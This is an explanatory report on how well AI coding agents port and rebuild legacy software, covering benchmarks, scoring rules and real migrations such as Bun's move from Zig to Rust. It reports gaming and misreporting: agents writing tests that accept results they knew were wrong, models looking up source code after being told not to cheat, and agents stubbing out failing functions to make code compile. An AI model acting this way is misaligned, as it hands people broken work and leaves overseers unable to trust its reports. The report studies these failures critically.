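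The researchers then planted small bugs in the code, for example by swapping a plus for a minus, and counted how many the tests caught. The original C++ tests caught 56% on average, and the translated tests caught 49% to 51%. The translated tests caught fewer bugs than the originals in 55% of the projects, and in the worst case the share caught fell by almost 70%. Some of the difference may come from the languages themselves, since the bugs in the Rust code could not exactly match those in the C++.

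Pasternak and colleagues also examined how agents write new tests. In 11% of 675 runs, they found tests that accepted wrong or accidental results, including some that the agent had recognised as errors. An agent that ports the water company's billing program could make the same mistake if it rounded each charge to the nearest cent and then wrote a test that checks for a bill of 27.39 euros. The test would pass even though the correct bill is 27.37 euros.

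## How well do agents port and rebuild whole programs?

By late 2026 the best agents could port a small or medium-sized program so that it passed most hidden tests, but they seldom reproduced one completely. In a benchmark of ports between languages, the top model passed 87% of the hidden tests. In another benchmark, agents had to rebuild programs without seeing the source code, and the best model passed every test for 19% of the programs.

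Scores depend so much on the rules that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44% on one of these benchmarks, 56% on another and 0% on a third.

### Ports with the source code in view

In Code Migration, Vals AI gives an agent a working program and its source code and asks for the same program in another language. Thirty of the 40 programs are command-line programs written in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust or C++. The agent ports each one into the other four languages, for a total of 120 ports. The remaining ten are COBOL systems, some open-source and the others built by Vals AI, which the agent ports to Java. Together they include the batch jobs, file formats, terminal screens and stored data common in old business systems.

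The agent works offline and submits new code with instructions for building it. Vals AI then runs tests the agent has never seen, roughly 100 to 400 for each command-line port. A separate checker gives a score of zero to any submission that calls the old program, stores the expected outputs or uses the wrong language.

The score is the average share of hidden tests passed, and the command-line programs count for three quarters of it. On 29 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 led version 1 of the benchmark with 69.8%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 68.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 67.7%. Sonnet 5.5 took 3 hours 20 minutes and cost $76 per task on average. GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, scored within five points of it for $6.51.

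The target language made little difference on average. Across all 79 models, the average pass rate ranged from 21.9% for ports to Rust to 23.1% for ports to Java. Individual models varied more. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, passed 77% of the tests in Java but only 56% in Rust.

The COBOL result can be worked out from the overall score and the command-line score. For Sonnet 5.5 these are 69.83% and 69.8%, so

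COBOL score = (69.83 − 0.75 × 69.8) / 0.25 ≈ 70%

The same calculation gives about 70% for eight of the ten highest-ranked models and for Mistral Large 4, which passed only 17% of the tests on the command-line programs. No model scores higher. The most likely explanation is that no model earned any credit on three of the ten COBOL systems, while many did almost perfectly on the other seven. Those three may have been very hard, or something may have been wrong with the tasks or their tests. Either way, version 1 could not separate models that are excellent at COBOL migration from mediocre ones.

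Version 1.1 of the benchmark replaced version 1 in autumn 2026. Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* ranks Sonnet 5.5 first on it with 86.9%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 81.0% and GPT-6 Astra with 80.6%. The models are the same as before, but their scores rose by 13 to 17 points because Vals AI switched to a harness called Pi and revised the test suites. It made both changes at once, so the new scores don't show how much each contributed. If the scoring weights haven't changed, a perfect COBOL score would have added only 7.5 points to Sonnet 5.5's total, so its scores on the command-line programs must have risen too.

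Complete ports were much rarer. In version 1, Claude Fable 5 passed every hidden test on 6 of the 120 command-line ports, and Vals AI describes it as the only model to complete any. That description may predate Sonnet 5.5's result, because the accompanying commentary still lists GPT-6 Astra as the leader. Astra completed no ports, although it passed at least half of the tests on 89, compared with 73 for Fable 5, which ranked tenth overall. Vals AI's announcement of version 1.1 gives averages but no count of complete ports.

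Vals AI also rates how readable, well documented and well organised the new code is. These ratings don't affect the score, and the models that pass the most tests don't always get the highest ratings. For an owner who wants to replace unmaintainable COBOL, the ratings may matter as much as passing the last few tests.

### MirrorCode and the missing source code

Epoch AI, a research group, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, created MirrorCode. According to Epoch AI, the agent gets a program's documentation, a copy of the program that it can run but not read, and on average about two thirds of the tests, but no internet access. It must rewrite the whole program in a language Epoch AI chose, and the new program's output must match the original's exactly, including error messages.

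Rebuilding a program is harder than porting it in one respect, because the agent can't follow the old code's structure and must design its own. But the agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes, so it can find some of the cases it still gets wrong.

The 25 programs fall into small, medium and large groups. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks in the first full set of results, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32%. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, and none rebuilt a large one. Failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

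Epoch AI's most prominent example is gotree, the 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit mentioned earlier. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI writes that the model solved the task, but adds in a footnote that the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. They failed on an edge case in a rarely used command for changing date annotations, so gotree still counts as unsolved under the benchmark's own rule.

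Another run, on one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. It presumably also fell short, since no model solved a large program.

The current leaderboard uses different rules. Epoch AI has dropped the small programs, and agents write each of the remaining 15 in two languages, usually Go and Ada. They get three attempts at each of these 30 tasks. An attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and last up to seven days, so a 19-day run would no longer be allowed. In the original study, most attempts could use only 1 billion tokens but had no time limit. The 56% figure therefore isn't comparable to a leaderboard score. The same model would probably score lower on the leaderboard, which leaves out the programs that every model could rebuild.

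Ada is a useful check on contamination because models have seen relatively little Ada code. A model that remembers gotree's Go code can't simply reproduce it in Ada, though it may still remember the design. Epoch AI also screens for memorised code and keeps three of its 25 programs private, two of which count towards the leaderboard.

### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar task with less help. For each of 200 open-source programs, agents got only the documentation and a copy they could run but not read. They could write in any language, but they had no internet access and never saw a test, and each attempt could last six hours or 1,000 steps. The median program has 8,635 lines, and the programs range from 212 lines to 2.7 million. They include the SQLite database, the PHP language interpreter and the video tool FFmpeg.

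When the benchmark came out in May 2026, none of nine models could rebuild any program completely. Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

Progress since then has been fast but uneven. By early December, Vals AI had run newer models on ProgramBench and found that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 19.0% of the programs (38) and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 18.5% (37). Other strong models completed far fewer in Vals AI's tests, with 2.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. xAI's Grok 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 43 programs but completed only one.

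Yang and colleagues had an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each program's source code and write tests based on what the program did. The agent repeatedly measured which lines its tests had run and added tests to reach the rest. The researchers then discarded any test that a dummy program could pass, which left a median of 770 tests per program. In a sample of 100 programs, the tests ran 80% of the code on average, compared with 57% for the tests that the programs' own developers had written.

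With this method, the agent that wrote the tests could read the source, but the agent under test can only run the program. Suppose the water company's billing program has customer types 1 to 9, and households of type 7 pay no sewerage charge in any month when their meter shows zero. An agent that reads the code will see this rule and write a test for it, but the agent under test will discover it only by trying type 7 together with a reading of zero.

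Yang and colleagues answer that an agent can discover anything a test expects by running the same command on the original program. They also audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the documentation. This is a good reply to the claim that the tasks are impossible, but it does less to show that they are fair, because an agent has to guess which of a vast number of inputs are worth trying.

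Yang and colleagues also tested for memorised code by rerunning ProgramBench and requiring each agent to use a different language from the original. If the models had mostly been recalling the original code, they should all have done worse. Opus 4.7 and its predecessor did, but the three OpenAI models each improved by 4.2% and the rest barely changed. Memory may have helped the two Opus models in the first run, or they may have been weaker in the languages required for the second.

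In another experiment, the researchers gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. Nine AI judges then read the record of each run. By majority vote, they found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cheated on 36% of the tasks, mostly by looking up the source code, and that two other models had cheated on about 20%. But the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these three models' tasks. Yang and colleagues concluded that such a benchmark has to block the internet, because nobody can reliably detect the cheating afterwards.

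The rebuilt programs are typically shorter than the originals and have fewer files. Among attempts that passed at least three quarters of the tests, the median program had 1,173 lines in three files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the original. Some of the difference is probably missing functionality, since many of these attempts failed some tests, though short code is often good code. Programs that keep nearly everything in one file might also be harder to maintain.

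### How one model scored both 56% and 0%

Opus 4.7 rebuilt more than half of the programs in MirrorCode and none in ProgramBench, although both benchmarks hide the source code and count only perfect results.

The visible tests probably explain much of the gap. In MirrorCode, an agent with a finished first version can run hundreds of checks and see which ones fail. In ProgramBench, it has to devise its own checks and decide when the work is done. The agents tended to stop early. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program, compared with $251 on gotree. Across all nine models, agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98% of attempts. Yang and colleagues infer that the time and step limits did not hold the models back, which seems right. It also means that the agents kept submitting incorrect programs when they still had hours left to test them.

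OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the most extreme case, averaging 16 calls to the model and 33 cents per program. It usually wrote almost all of its code in one go, and in about 40% of its attempts it never edited a file after writing it. A score of zero under these conditions reflects both how little the model checked its work and how well it can program.

A better harness can counter this habit. *HarnessPro* (2026), a study of harnesses that improve themselves, includes one for ProgramBench that instructs GPT-5.5 to study the documentation, probe the original program, compare its own version with it, and leave enough time for a clean rebuild at the end. More effort alone is not enough, however. In Vals AI's runs, Grok 4.7 cost $46 per program, about twelve times as much as Opus 4.7 in May, but completed only one of the 200.

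The choice of programs also affects the results. Epoch AI's 25 programs include a group of small ones that every model could rebuild. Yang and colleagues collected 200 programs with a largely automatic procedure that mainly required each one to compile and run.

Opus 4.7's third score, 43.9% in version 1 of Code Migration, is an average over tests, so it is worse than it looks next to the other two. In MirrorCode, even failed attempts typically passed 90% of the tests. Models therefore often passed a smaller share of tests in Code Migration, where they could read the source code, than in MirrorCode, where they couldn't. This doesn't show that reading the source hurts, because the benchmarks use different programs, and in Code Migration the agent sees no tests and Opus 4.7 worked for only 72 minutes per task. Measuring the effect of reading the source would require testing agents on the same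 programs with and without it.

### Ten ports that average 95%

Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro passed 69.8% of the tests in ProgramBench but rebuilt only one of the 200 programs, a score of 0.5%. Sonnet 5.5 topped the leaderboard in version 1 of Code Migration with the same figure, 69.8%.

In an invented example, ten water companies each ask agent A to port a billing program, and each port is run against 200 hidden tests. The ports pass 199, 198, 197, 196, 195, 192, 190, 186, 180 and 167 of them. Together they pass 1,900 of 2,000 tests, or 95%, but no port passes all 200.

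Agent B ports the same ten programs. Five of its ports pass all 200 tests and the other five pass 120, so its average pass rate is 80%.

| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tests passed | 95% | 80% |
| Ports that pass at least 95% of tests | 70% | 50% |
| Ports that pass at least 99% of tests | 20% | 50% |
| Ports that pass every test | 0% | 50% |

Agent A is better by the first two rules and worse by the others. The ranking of Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra in Code Migration also depends on the rule, since Astra has the higher average but Fable 5 produced all the complete ports.

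Which agent a company should prefer depends on whether engineers will check and repair every port. If they will, agent A leaves them 100 failed tests to deal with, compared with 400 for agent B. If they won't, only agent B has delivered software that the company could use. The company would still have to find out which five ports work, and it wouldn't have a benchmark's hidden tests to check them with.

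An average also gives every test equal weight. Agent A's best port fails a single test. If that is the only test of the rule that rounds each charge down, the port will miscalculate a large share of real bills. If the test checks the wording of an error message, the port may be ready to use.

Complete success gets harder as the number of tests grows. Suppose that a port passes each test with probability p, and that the tests are independent. The chance of passing all n tests is then

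P(all pass) = pⁿ

If a port has a 99% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it has a 37% chance of passing all the tests in a set of 100, a 2% chance with 400 and a 0.04% chance with 770, the median number in ProgramBench. For an even chance of passing all 770, its chance of passing each test has to be above 99.9%. Real failures come in clusters, because one mistake in reading dates can break thirty tests at once, so a port's true chances are better than these figures. Still, adding tests can make a benchmark much harder under an all-or-nothing rule. Yang and colleagues think the strict rule is right, because a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, and they regard the share of tests passed as useful only for comparing models.

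### Reading the scores side by side

The benchmarks below all measure whether agents can reproduce or repair existing software, and all the results date from 2026.

| Benchmark | Source visible | Tests visible | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Migration 1.1 | Yes | None | Average share of tests passed | 86.9%, Claude Sonnet 5.5, autumn |
| Code Migration 1 | Yes | None | Average share of tests passed | 69.8%, Claude Sonnet 5.5, October |
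| Code Migration 1, command-line ports | Yes | None | Ports passing every test | 5%, Claude Fable 5, October |
| MirrorCode, original study | No | About two thirds | Attempts passing every test | 56%, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| ProgramBench | No | None | Programs passing every test | 0% for nine models, May; 19.0%, Claude Fable 5.2, December |
| Legacy-Bench | Depends on the task | Not stated | Tasks passed | 42.5%, GPT-5.3 Codex, April |
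| SWE Refactor Bench | Yes | None | Migrations passing an audit, every test and six verifying agents | 5.4% of all attempts, August |

The 5.4% for SWE Refactor Bench is low partly because Hong and colleagues counted attempts by weak configurations as well as strong ones, while most of the other rows show only the best model. The highest-scoring configuration had 25% of its migrations accepted.

Legacy-Bench, made by Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid, comes closest to covering the languages of real legacy systems. Its tasks use COBOL, Fortran, BASIC, assembly language and old versions of C and Java. Factory's *Legacy Bench* (2026) reports that the best combination in April was Droid running OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 42.5%. Only some of the tasks are migrations, such as moving a fluid dynamics program from Fortran to C++ without changing its numerical results. Others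 involve fixing bugs or adding functions, so the overall score is a poor measure of migration ability in particular.

Factory's results allow a comparison of harnesses, because it ran four models both in Droid and in the agent made by each model's developer. All four did better in Droid, by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points. Factory has an interest in that result, and the smaller gaps could be chance.

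Other tests have found bigger effects. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared OpenAI models in the company's own Codex harness and in a bare command line, on a benchmark of changes to existing software. Codex raised GPT-5's score by 25% but the newer GPT-5.4's by only 4%. If recent models depend less on their harness, the revised tests more likely caused most of the jump between the two versions of Code Migration. But a harness has to manage a much longer record of the work in a port that runs for hours than in a short task, so Pi may have made a real difference.

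The origin of the tests also affects scores, though less visibly. Epoch AI took tests from the original programs' own test suites and from real data, and used language models to write more. For ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues had an agent write tests that reach as much of the code as possible, including rarely used branches. A port that handles everything customers do could therefore score better on Epoch AI's tests than on ProgramBench's. Models from the same company may also tend to test and handle the same edge cases, and Anthropic's models lead ProgramBench, whose tests an Anthropic model wrote. Any advantage from this can't be large, since the expected answers come from the original program, not the model, but nobody has measured it.

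Program size has a clearer effect. In MirrorCode, success rates fell from nearly 100% on the small programs to zero on the large ones. In ProgramBench, all the models did better on simple tools such as the file browser nnn than on FFmpeg or PHP, and mostly the same programs were hard for all of them. Gotree has 16,000 lines, which makes it about a fifteenth the size of the airport's flight database, the smallest of the four legacy systems Strobl studied.

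Test suites also tend to cover less of a very large program. Yang and colleagues' tests ran 86% of the lines of Miller, a 49,000-line tool for processing data files, but only 47% of FFmpeg's 486,000 lines. An agent could therefore pass every FFmpeg test while the behavior of more than half the original code went unchecked.

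## What has happened when agents migrated real systems?

In May 2026, agents moved Bun, a program of more than half a million lines, to another programming language in 11 days, and the new version is now in wide use. Detailed accounts of such migrations are still rare, and most come from people who built the tools or ran the project. In the five migrations described here, agents wrote most of the new code, while people set the goal and decided what the new program had to match. The Bun migration has by far the fullest record of what broke afterwards.

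### Five migrations

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript and TypeScript, installs packages and runs tests. Users download it more than 22 million times a month. Its developers wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory by hand, and their mistakes kept causing crashes and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the move to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for the rewrite.

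Kling, the founder of a new web browser called Ladybird, used agents to port part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. This part reads a program and turns it into simple instructions called bytecode. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (2026), Kling estimates that the same work would have taken him several months by hand.

Mistral's Fortran project was for a European energy operator, which uses the program to simulate underground reservoirs. Alves and colleagues took 12 features from two modules of a Visual Basic 6 system that has helped run shopping centres for over two decades. One module measures each shop's water and energy use and calculates what the shop owes, much like the water company's billing program. *CodeMeepo* (Habibi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of agents on several programs, including xcvrd, which manages the plug-in optical modules of network switches.

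| Project | Size and languages | Tests at the start | Time | Computing cost | In service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 535,496 lines, Zig to Rust | Over 60,000 | 11 days | About $165,000 | Yes |
| Ladybird | About 25,000 lines of Rust, from C++ | Over 65,000 | About two weeks | Not stated | C++ version kept alongside |
| Reservoir simulator | 40,000 lines, Fortran 77 to C++ | None | A week for the first of three attempts | Not in Mistral's summary | Not in Mistral's summary |
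| Shopping centre features | 35,970 lines, Visual Basic 6 to C# | None reported | 59 minutes | $50.29 | Not reported |
| xcvrd | 15,554 lines, Python to Rust | 105, written for the study | Not stated | Not stated | Not reported |

The costs cover only model use. Sumner doesn't say how many hours he worked, and Alves and colleagues don't count the time their engineer spent preparing and checking the migration. Sumner's team also didn't have to pay the $165,000, since Anthropic staff don't pay for their tokens, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) points out.

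Migrating Bun cost about 31 cents per line of old code, while migrating the Visual Basic features cost about a seventh of a cent per line. The models and their prices differed, and so did the amount of checking. On Bun, agents reviewed every change twice and reran the tests for days. Alves and colleagues gave their agent a single session per feature, and it reproduced only 70% of the behaviour they had listed.

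None of the five projects was abandoned. Companies have little reason to publish accounts of abandoned projects, so these cases can't show how often agent migrations fail.

### What the new code had to match

Bun was unusually easy to check because its developers had written its tests in TypeScript. The tests run against the finished program, so they work unchanged whatever language Bun is written in. On one version of Linux, they make almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner reports that the port passed all the tests on every platform, with none skipped or deleted, and that he confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

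Kling set a stricter standard. A JavaScript engine turns a program's text into a tree and then the tree into bytecode, and he required the C++ and Rust versions to match byte for byte at both stages. A difference in the tree points to a mistake in the parser, whereas a wrong final result could come from any part of the engine. The port caused no failures in 52,898 tests from the standard JavaScript suite or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own. Kling then browsed the web with both versions running at once and compared their output, in effect a small parallel run.

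For the reservoir simulator, Mistral first had to create an oracle. Its engineers added routines to the Fortran program that save its state at chosen points, and a test framework that loads those states into the new C++ code. In one run, the old program calculated a gas density of 42.71834, which became the expected result for the C++ function. The client's reservoir engineers picked the intermediate values that mattered most. This method works for almost any program that still runs, but it covers only the situations someone has thought to record.

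The simulator's documentation was scattered across old PDFs and comments in the code. Mistral drew a tree of which routines call which and had over a hundred agents document the routines from the bottom up, so that each agent could build on existing descriptions of the routines called by the one it was documenting. Another agent reviewed their work on a schedule. Mistral considers the resulting documentation one of the project's main benefits.

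The xcvrd program is hard to test alone because it works through three databases and the switch's hardware, so Habibi and colleagues wrote 105 tests that run it on a virtual switch with emulated optical modules. The tests plug in and remove modules, inject faults and check what the program writes to the databases. They don't depend on the program's internal code, so they can grade the Python original and the Rust port in the same way.

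Alves and colleagues relied on the engineer who maintains the shopping centre system to check the migration. Before the agent started, he read the old code and listed 160 business rules and 171 database operations. After the agent finished, he looked for each of them in the new code and compared what the two versions wrote to the database. He knows the system well, but he also co-wrote the study, and nobody else repeated his checks.

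### How agents divided the code

Habibi and colleagues designed CodeMeepo around the problem that an agent may misread the old code and then write tests containing the same mistake. People therefore supply the acceptance tests before the migration, and the agents have instructions not to change them. A finished port has to meet the following conditions:

- it builds in its new environment;
- it passes all the acceptance tests;
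- every part of the old program within the project's scope has a real counterpart in the new one.

The last condition matters because a port can pass every test and still lack a part that no test uses.

CodeMeepo divides the work into milestones. The first produces a program that only has to build and start, and each later one adds a slice of functions and the tests for them. If τ₀, τ₁ and so on are the sets of tests that the milestones add, then milestone k has to pass

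G_k = τ₀ ∪ τ₁ ∪ … ∪ τ_k

If the water company ported water charges at one milestone and sewerage charges at the next, the second milestone would count as done only if the water charges were still correct.

In CodeMeepo, one agent writes the code and another runs the tests. The first gets a report on what failed and why, but doesn't see the tests. If a milestone still fails after six attempts, CodeMeepo sets the failing tests aside, carries on, and retries them once later. A program with fixed rules, rather than a model, decides which agent runs next and when the job is over, so an agent can't end the job by announcing that it's finished.

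CodeMeepo's port of xcvrd passed all 105 tests. A single agent in GitHub's Copilot tool passed 27, and ReCodeAgent, an earlier multi-agent design that the researchers rebuilt for the comparison, passed 53. All three used Claude Sonnet 5. The perfect score is less impressive than it would be on hidden tests, because CodeMeepo spent the whole run fixing the failures these tests revealed. The other agents could run the tests too, but their designs made less use of them. The researchers did this work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They don't report a trial on real switches.

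Sumner divided Bun by file instead. Up to 64 agents worked at a time, for most of the job in groups of four. In each group, one agent wrote or repaired code, two looked for faults, and one applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. One reviewer noticed, for example, that some code released memory that another library was still using, even though the code had compiled without errors.

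Under this plan, nothing worked until agents had translated all 1,448 files. The first full compile then produced about 16,000 errors, which became the next list of tasks, followed by the failing tests. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner preferred this plan to gradual replacement because it avoids temporary code to connect the old and new parts. It was also less risky than it would be for a human team, since a failed attempt would have wasted a week or two instead of a year.

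### What the agents left out

Agents in these projects often left out parts of the old system. Of the 331 rules and operations that Alves and colleagues checked, the agent omitted 94 and got six others wrong, even though it had the old source code for every feature.

The agent reproduced 92% of the listed behaviour in simple features, 81% in medium ones and 47% in complex ones. In the feature that calculates each shop's consumption, it left out the entire procedure for approving meter readings. In another, the old program emailed managers about a purchase request and held it until they approved it, but the new one recorded the request without notifying anyone.

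The location of a rule also seemed to matter. The agent usually kept rules written in the classes that define the main business objects, but missed many that were in the code behind a form or depended on a setting. For example, the form for the list of product brands had a condition that hid invalid records, and the agent left it out. These results date from April 2026, cover only two complex features, and come from Claude Opus 4.6, which several newer models have since overtaken. Still, undocumented rules in unexpected places are also what make legacy code hard for people.

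After the planned milestones, a CodeMeepo agent compares the old and new programs part by part, and anything missing becomes a new milestone. In xcvrd, it found four missing behaviours that none of the 105 tests covered, including the original's command-line options and a short wait after someone inserts a module. Nobody has measured how many omissions the agent overlooks.

When Sumner asked his agents to make each part of Bun compile, some replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, and others wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

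At least one placeholder remained in the code. An agent had set the size of a storage block to 64 and noted in a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. All the tests passed, but some users' projects were large enough to reach the limit.

### What happened after the tests passed

By July 2026, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced, all of them fixed by then. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Bun's Zig code used assertions, which check that something is true while a program runs, and these ran in every build. The agents chose a kind of Rust assertion that is left out of the version users receive. One assertion also added a file to the list that Bun watches for changes. In the released version, though not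 in the one used for debugging, the file was no longer added, and some web pages stopped updating properly when a developer edited them.

The Rust version has been in real use since 17 June, when Anthropic began shipping it inside its coding agent Claude Code. Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Willison found a Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code that was newer than any public release. The database company Prisma checked the Rust version against memory leaks and a connection failure it had experienced before, and reports that the new version handled them perfectly. Prisma then ran the public test of its hosting service on the Rust version.

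The first stable release followed in August. Two weeks later, Sumner listed fixes for 202 issues in *Bun v1.4.1* (2026). He labelled at least 13 of them as regressions, meaning that the August release had broken something that used to work. For instance, some network requests timed out too early, and a command for deleting folders failed. It is unclear how many of the regressions came from the port, because the August release also added image processing, a job scheduler and many other features, any of which could have broken something. The figure of 19 therefore covers only what the team had found and traced to the port by July, and the true number is probably higher.

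Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be trusted to check a million lines of new code. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun's team, but the question is a good one. The tests could show that the two versions behave alike only in the cases they cover. Elsewhere, the port could keep the old bugs and add new ones, as the placeholder did. Rust's compiler rules out some kinds of memory error that tests tend to miss, though about 4% of the new code is in blocks where Rust relaxes these checks.

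Kelley also calls the new code unreviewed, which is too strong. Agents reviewed all of it, and Sumner read a lot of it next to the original, although he doesn't claim to have read everything. Kelley's criticism of the benefits that Sumner credits to Rust is better supported. On Windows, Bun shrank from 94 to 76 megabytes, but by Sumner's account the initial port saved only 3.8 of those 18 megabytes. Much of the rest came from later work on how the program is packaged. Kelley adds that Sumner doesn't say how long the new code takes to compile, which matters to the people who maintain it.

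Ladybird's record is shorter. In February 2026, Kling reported no regressions but kept the C++ version. Most of the engine was still C++ that spring, according to the security firm Calif's *MAD Bugs*.

### Whether change management sets the pace

Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* says that agents can finish converting code in months, but that "change management still sets the pace". Change management is the work of getting an organisation to approve and adopt a new system. Attributing the remaining delay to customers suits Anthropic, which sells agents. Anthropic recommends defining the target, a certificate (presumably the evidence that new code must have) and a promotion policy (presumably the rules for moving it into live use).

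Bun's dates still fit it. Agents converted the code in 11 days, and Sumner merged it on 14 May. Claude Code began using the port 34 days later, and the stable release came 98 days after the merge. When he merged the code, Sumner was "not yet confident enough to release it". In the following weeks the team put it through 11 rounds of security review and began feeding random input to its parsers around the clock. The team was also building new features for the same release, so the port didn't cause the whole delay.

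Ladybird has moved even more slowly. Kling expects the two languages to coexist for a long time, and the core team decides which parts to port and in what order. He asked contributors to check with the team before porting anything, so that nobody would waste time on code the team couldn't merge. A volunteer using agents can port code faster than the maintainers can decide whether they want it.

However, these are easy cases for change management. Bun's users could stay on the old version until they were ready, and Sumner could approve the merge himself. Alves and colleagues kept the old database. None of the accounts describes moving decades of records, retraining staff or switching a whole organisation over on one night, as TSB had to. Anthropic's advice is plausible for a bank or a government department, but these projects hardly test it.

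### What people still did

In every case, people chose the target language and decided what would count as a match. The cases differed in how much people did while the agents worked.

Mistral tried three arrangements. It first gave the agents full autonomy, with one agent for each Fortran routine. After a week they had produced C++ that worked but kept the old program's global variables and tangled jumps, and Mistral rejected it as Fortran in C++ syntax. Next it set up a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer agent for each module. The code was much better, but the agents would hit a bug, try a few fixes and get stuck with nobody to help. Mistral settled on having a person run the coder, tester and reviewer one module at a time and step in when they stalled.

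Sumner and Kling wanted the kind of literal translation that Mistral threw away. Their teams already understood the old code, and new code with the same structure was easier for them to compare and maintain. Both plan to tidy up the new code later. An agent can't tell from the source code whether the owner wants a literal translation.

Kling worked most closely with his agents, and he describes the project as "human-directed, not autonomous code generation". He steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts and decided what the Rust code should look like. Afterwards he had different models search the code for mistakes.

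Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, which produced a guide for the other agents. He also had agents determine how long each piece of data should stay in memory, and tried the method on three files before starting on the rest. Within two minutes of starting the full run, agents sharing a folder were undoing each other's work with version-control commands, so he banned those commands. He watched the output for most of the 11 days. When he saw a recurring fault, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

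The agents that rewrote Bun in Rust worked alone for long stretches. Gergely, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that they fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 in the morning while the team slept. Gergely thinks others could repeat the project if they have a very strong test suite, a large budget for tokens and a motivated engineer who knows the code well. Many owners of legacy systems don't have such tests or such an engineer.

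People intervened least in the two research projects, where they did most of their work before and after the agent ran. For xcvrd, the researchers built the virtual switch, wrote the 105 tests and supplied a brief that listed the required interfaces and what to omit. For the shopping centre system, the agent completed all 12 features alone in less than an hour. The engineer then checked 331 rules and operations by hand and found that 100 were missing or wrong.

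## Does the human record predict how AI agents will do?

The human record is a fair guide to which parts of a migration will trouble agents, but a poor guide to how often agents will fail. Agents face the same undocumented rules and dirty data as human teams. They may avoid some of the problems of running a large team for years, but they also fail in ways that people rarely do.

### The argument from human failure

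The argument that agents will struggle because people have struggled goes roughly like this:

- People often fail at legacy migrations.
- They fail because of particular difficulties, such as undocumented rules, bad data and poor control of the project.
- Agents face the same difficulties.
- Agents will therefore find migrations harder than their results on shorter coding tasks suggest.

The evidence that people often fail at legacy migrations is limited. The large datasets cover IT projects of every kind, and in them a typical project finishes close to its budget, while a minority go very badly wrong.

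A rate of human overruns also can't be converted into a rate of agent failures, because overruns and agent scores measure different things. A team that budgets one year for a port and delivers it without errors after two has a 100% overrun, but an agent that takes twice as long as expected can still get full marks. An agent that finishes early but gets one bill wrong may score zero, while a human team would fix the bill and nobody would record a failure.

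The claim about causes rests mainly on a few inquiries into disasters, and many of the faults they found were managers' decisions. When executives cancel a pilot, the result gives little evidence of how hard the code was to convert.

The claim that agents face the same difficulties as people holds better for difficulties in the old code and data than for those that come from people working together. Agents have already missed behaviour that came from a library and rules hidden behind forms.

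Even if all of this were true, the conclusion would still depend on the assumption that work that is hard for people is about equally hard for agents. It also compares migrations with expectations based on shorter tasks, so it requires a way to extrapolate from short tasks to long ones.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in 2025. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It describes how hard the tasks are, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in much less time.

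METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the typical number of attempts at about four. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's human time. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

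METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope, β, of roughly 0.6 on METR's original tasks. At that slope, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. An agent with this slope and a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 35% of 24-hour tasks and 14% of 96-hour tasks.

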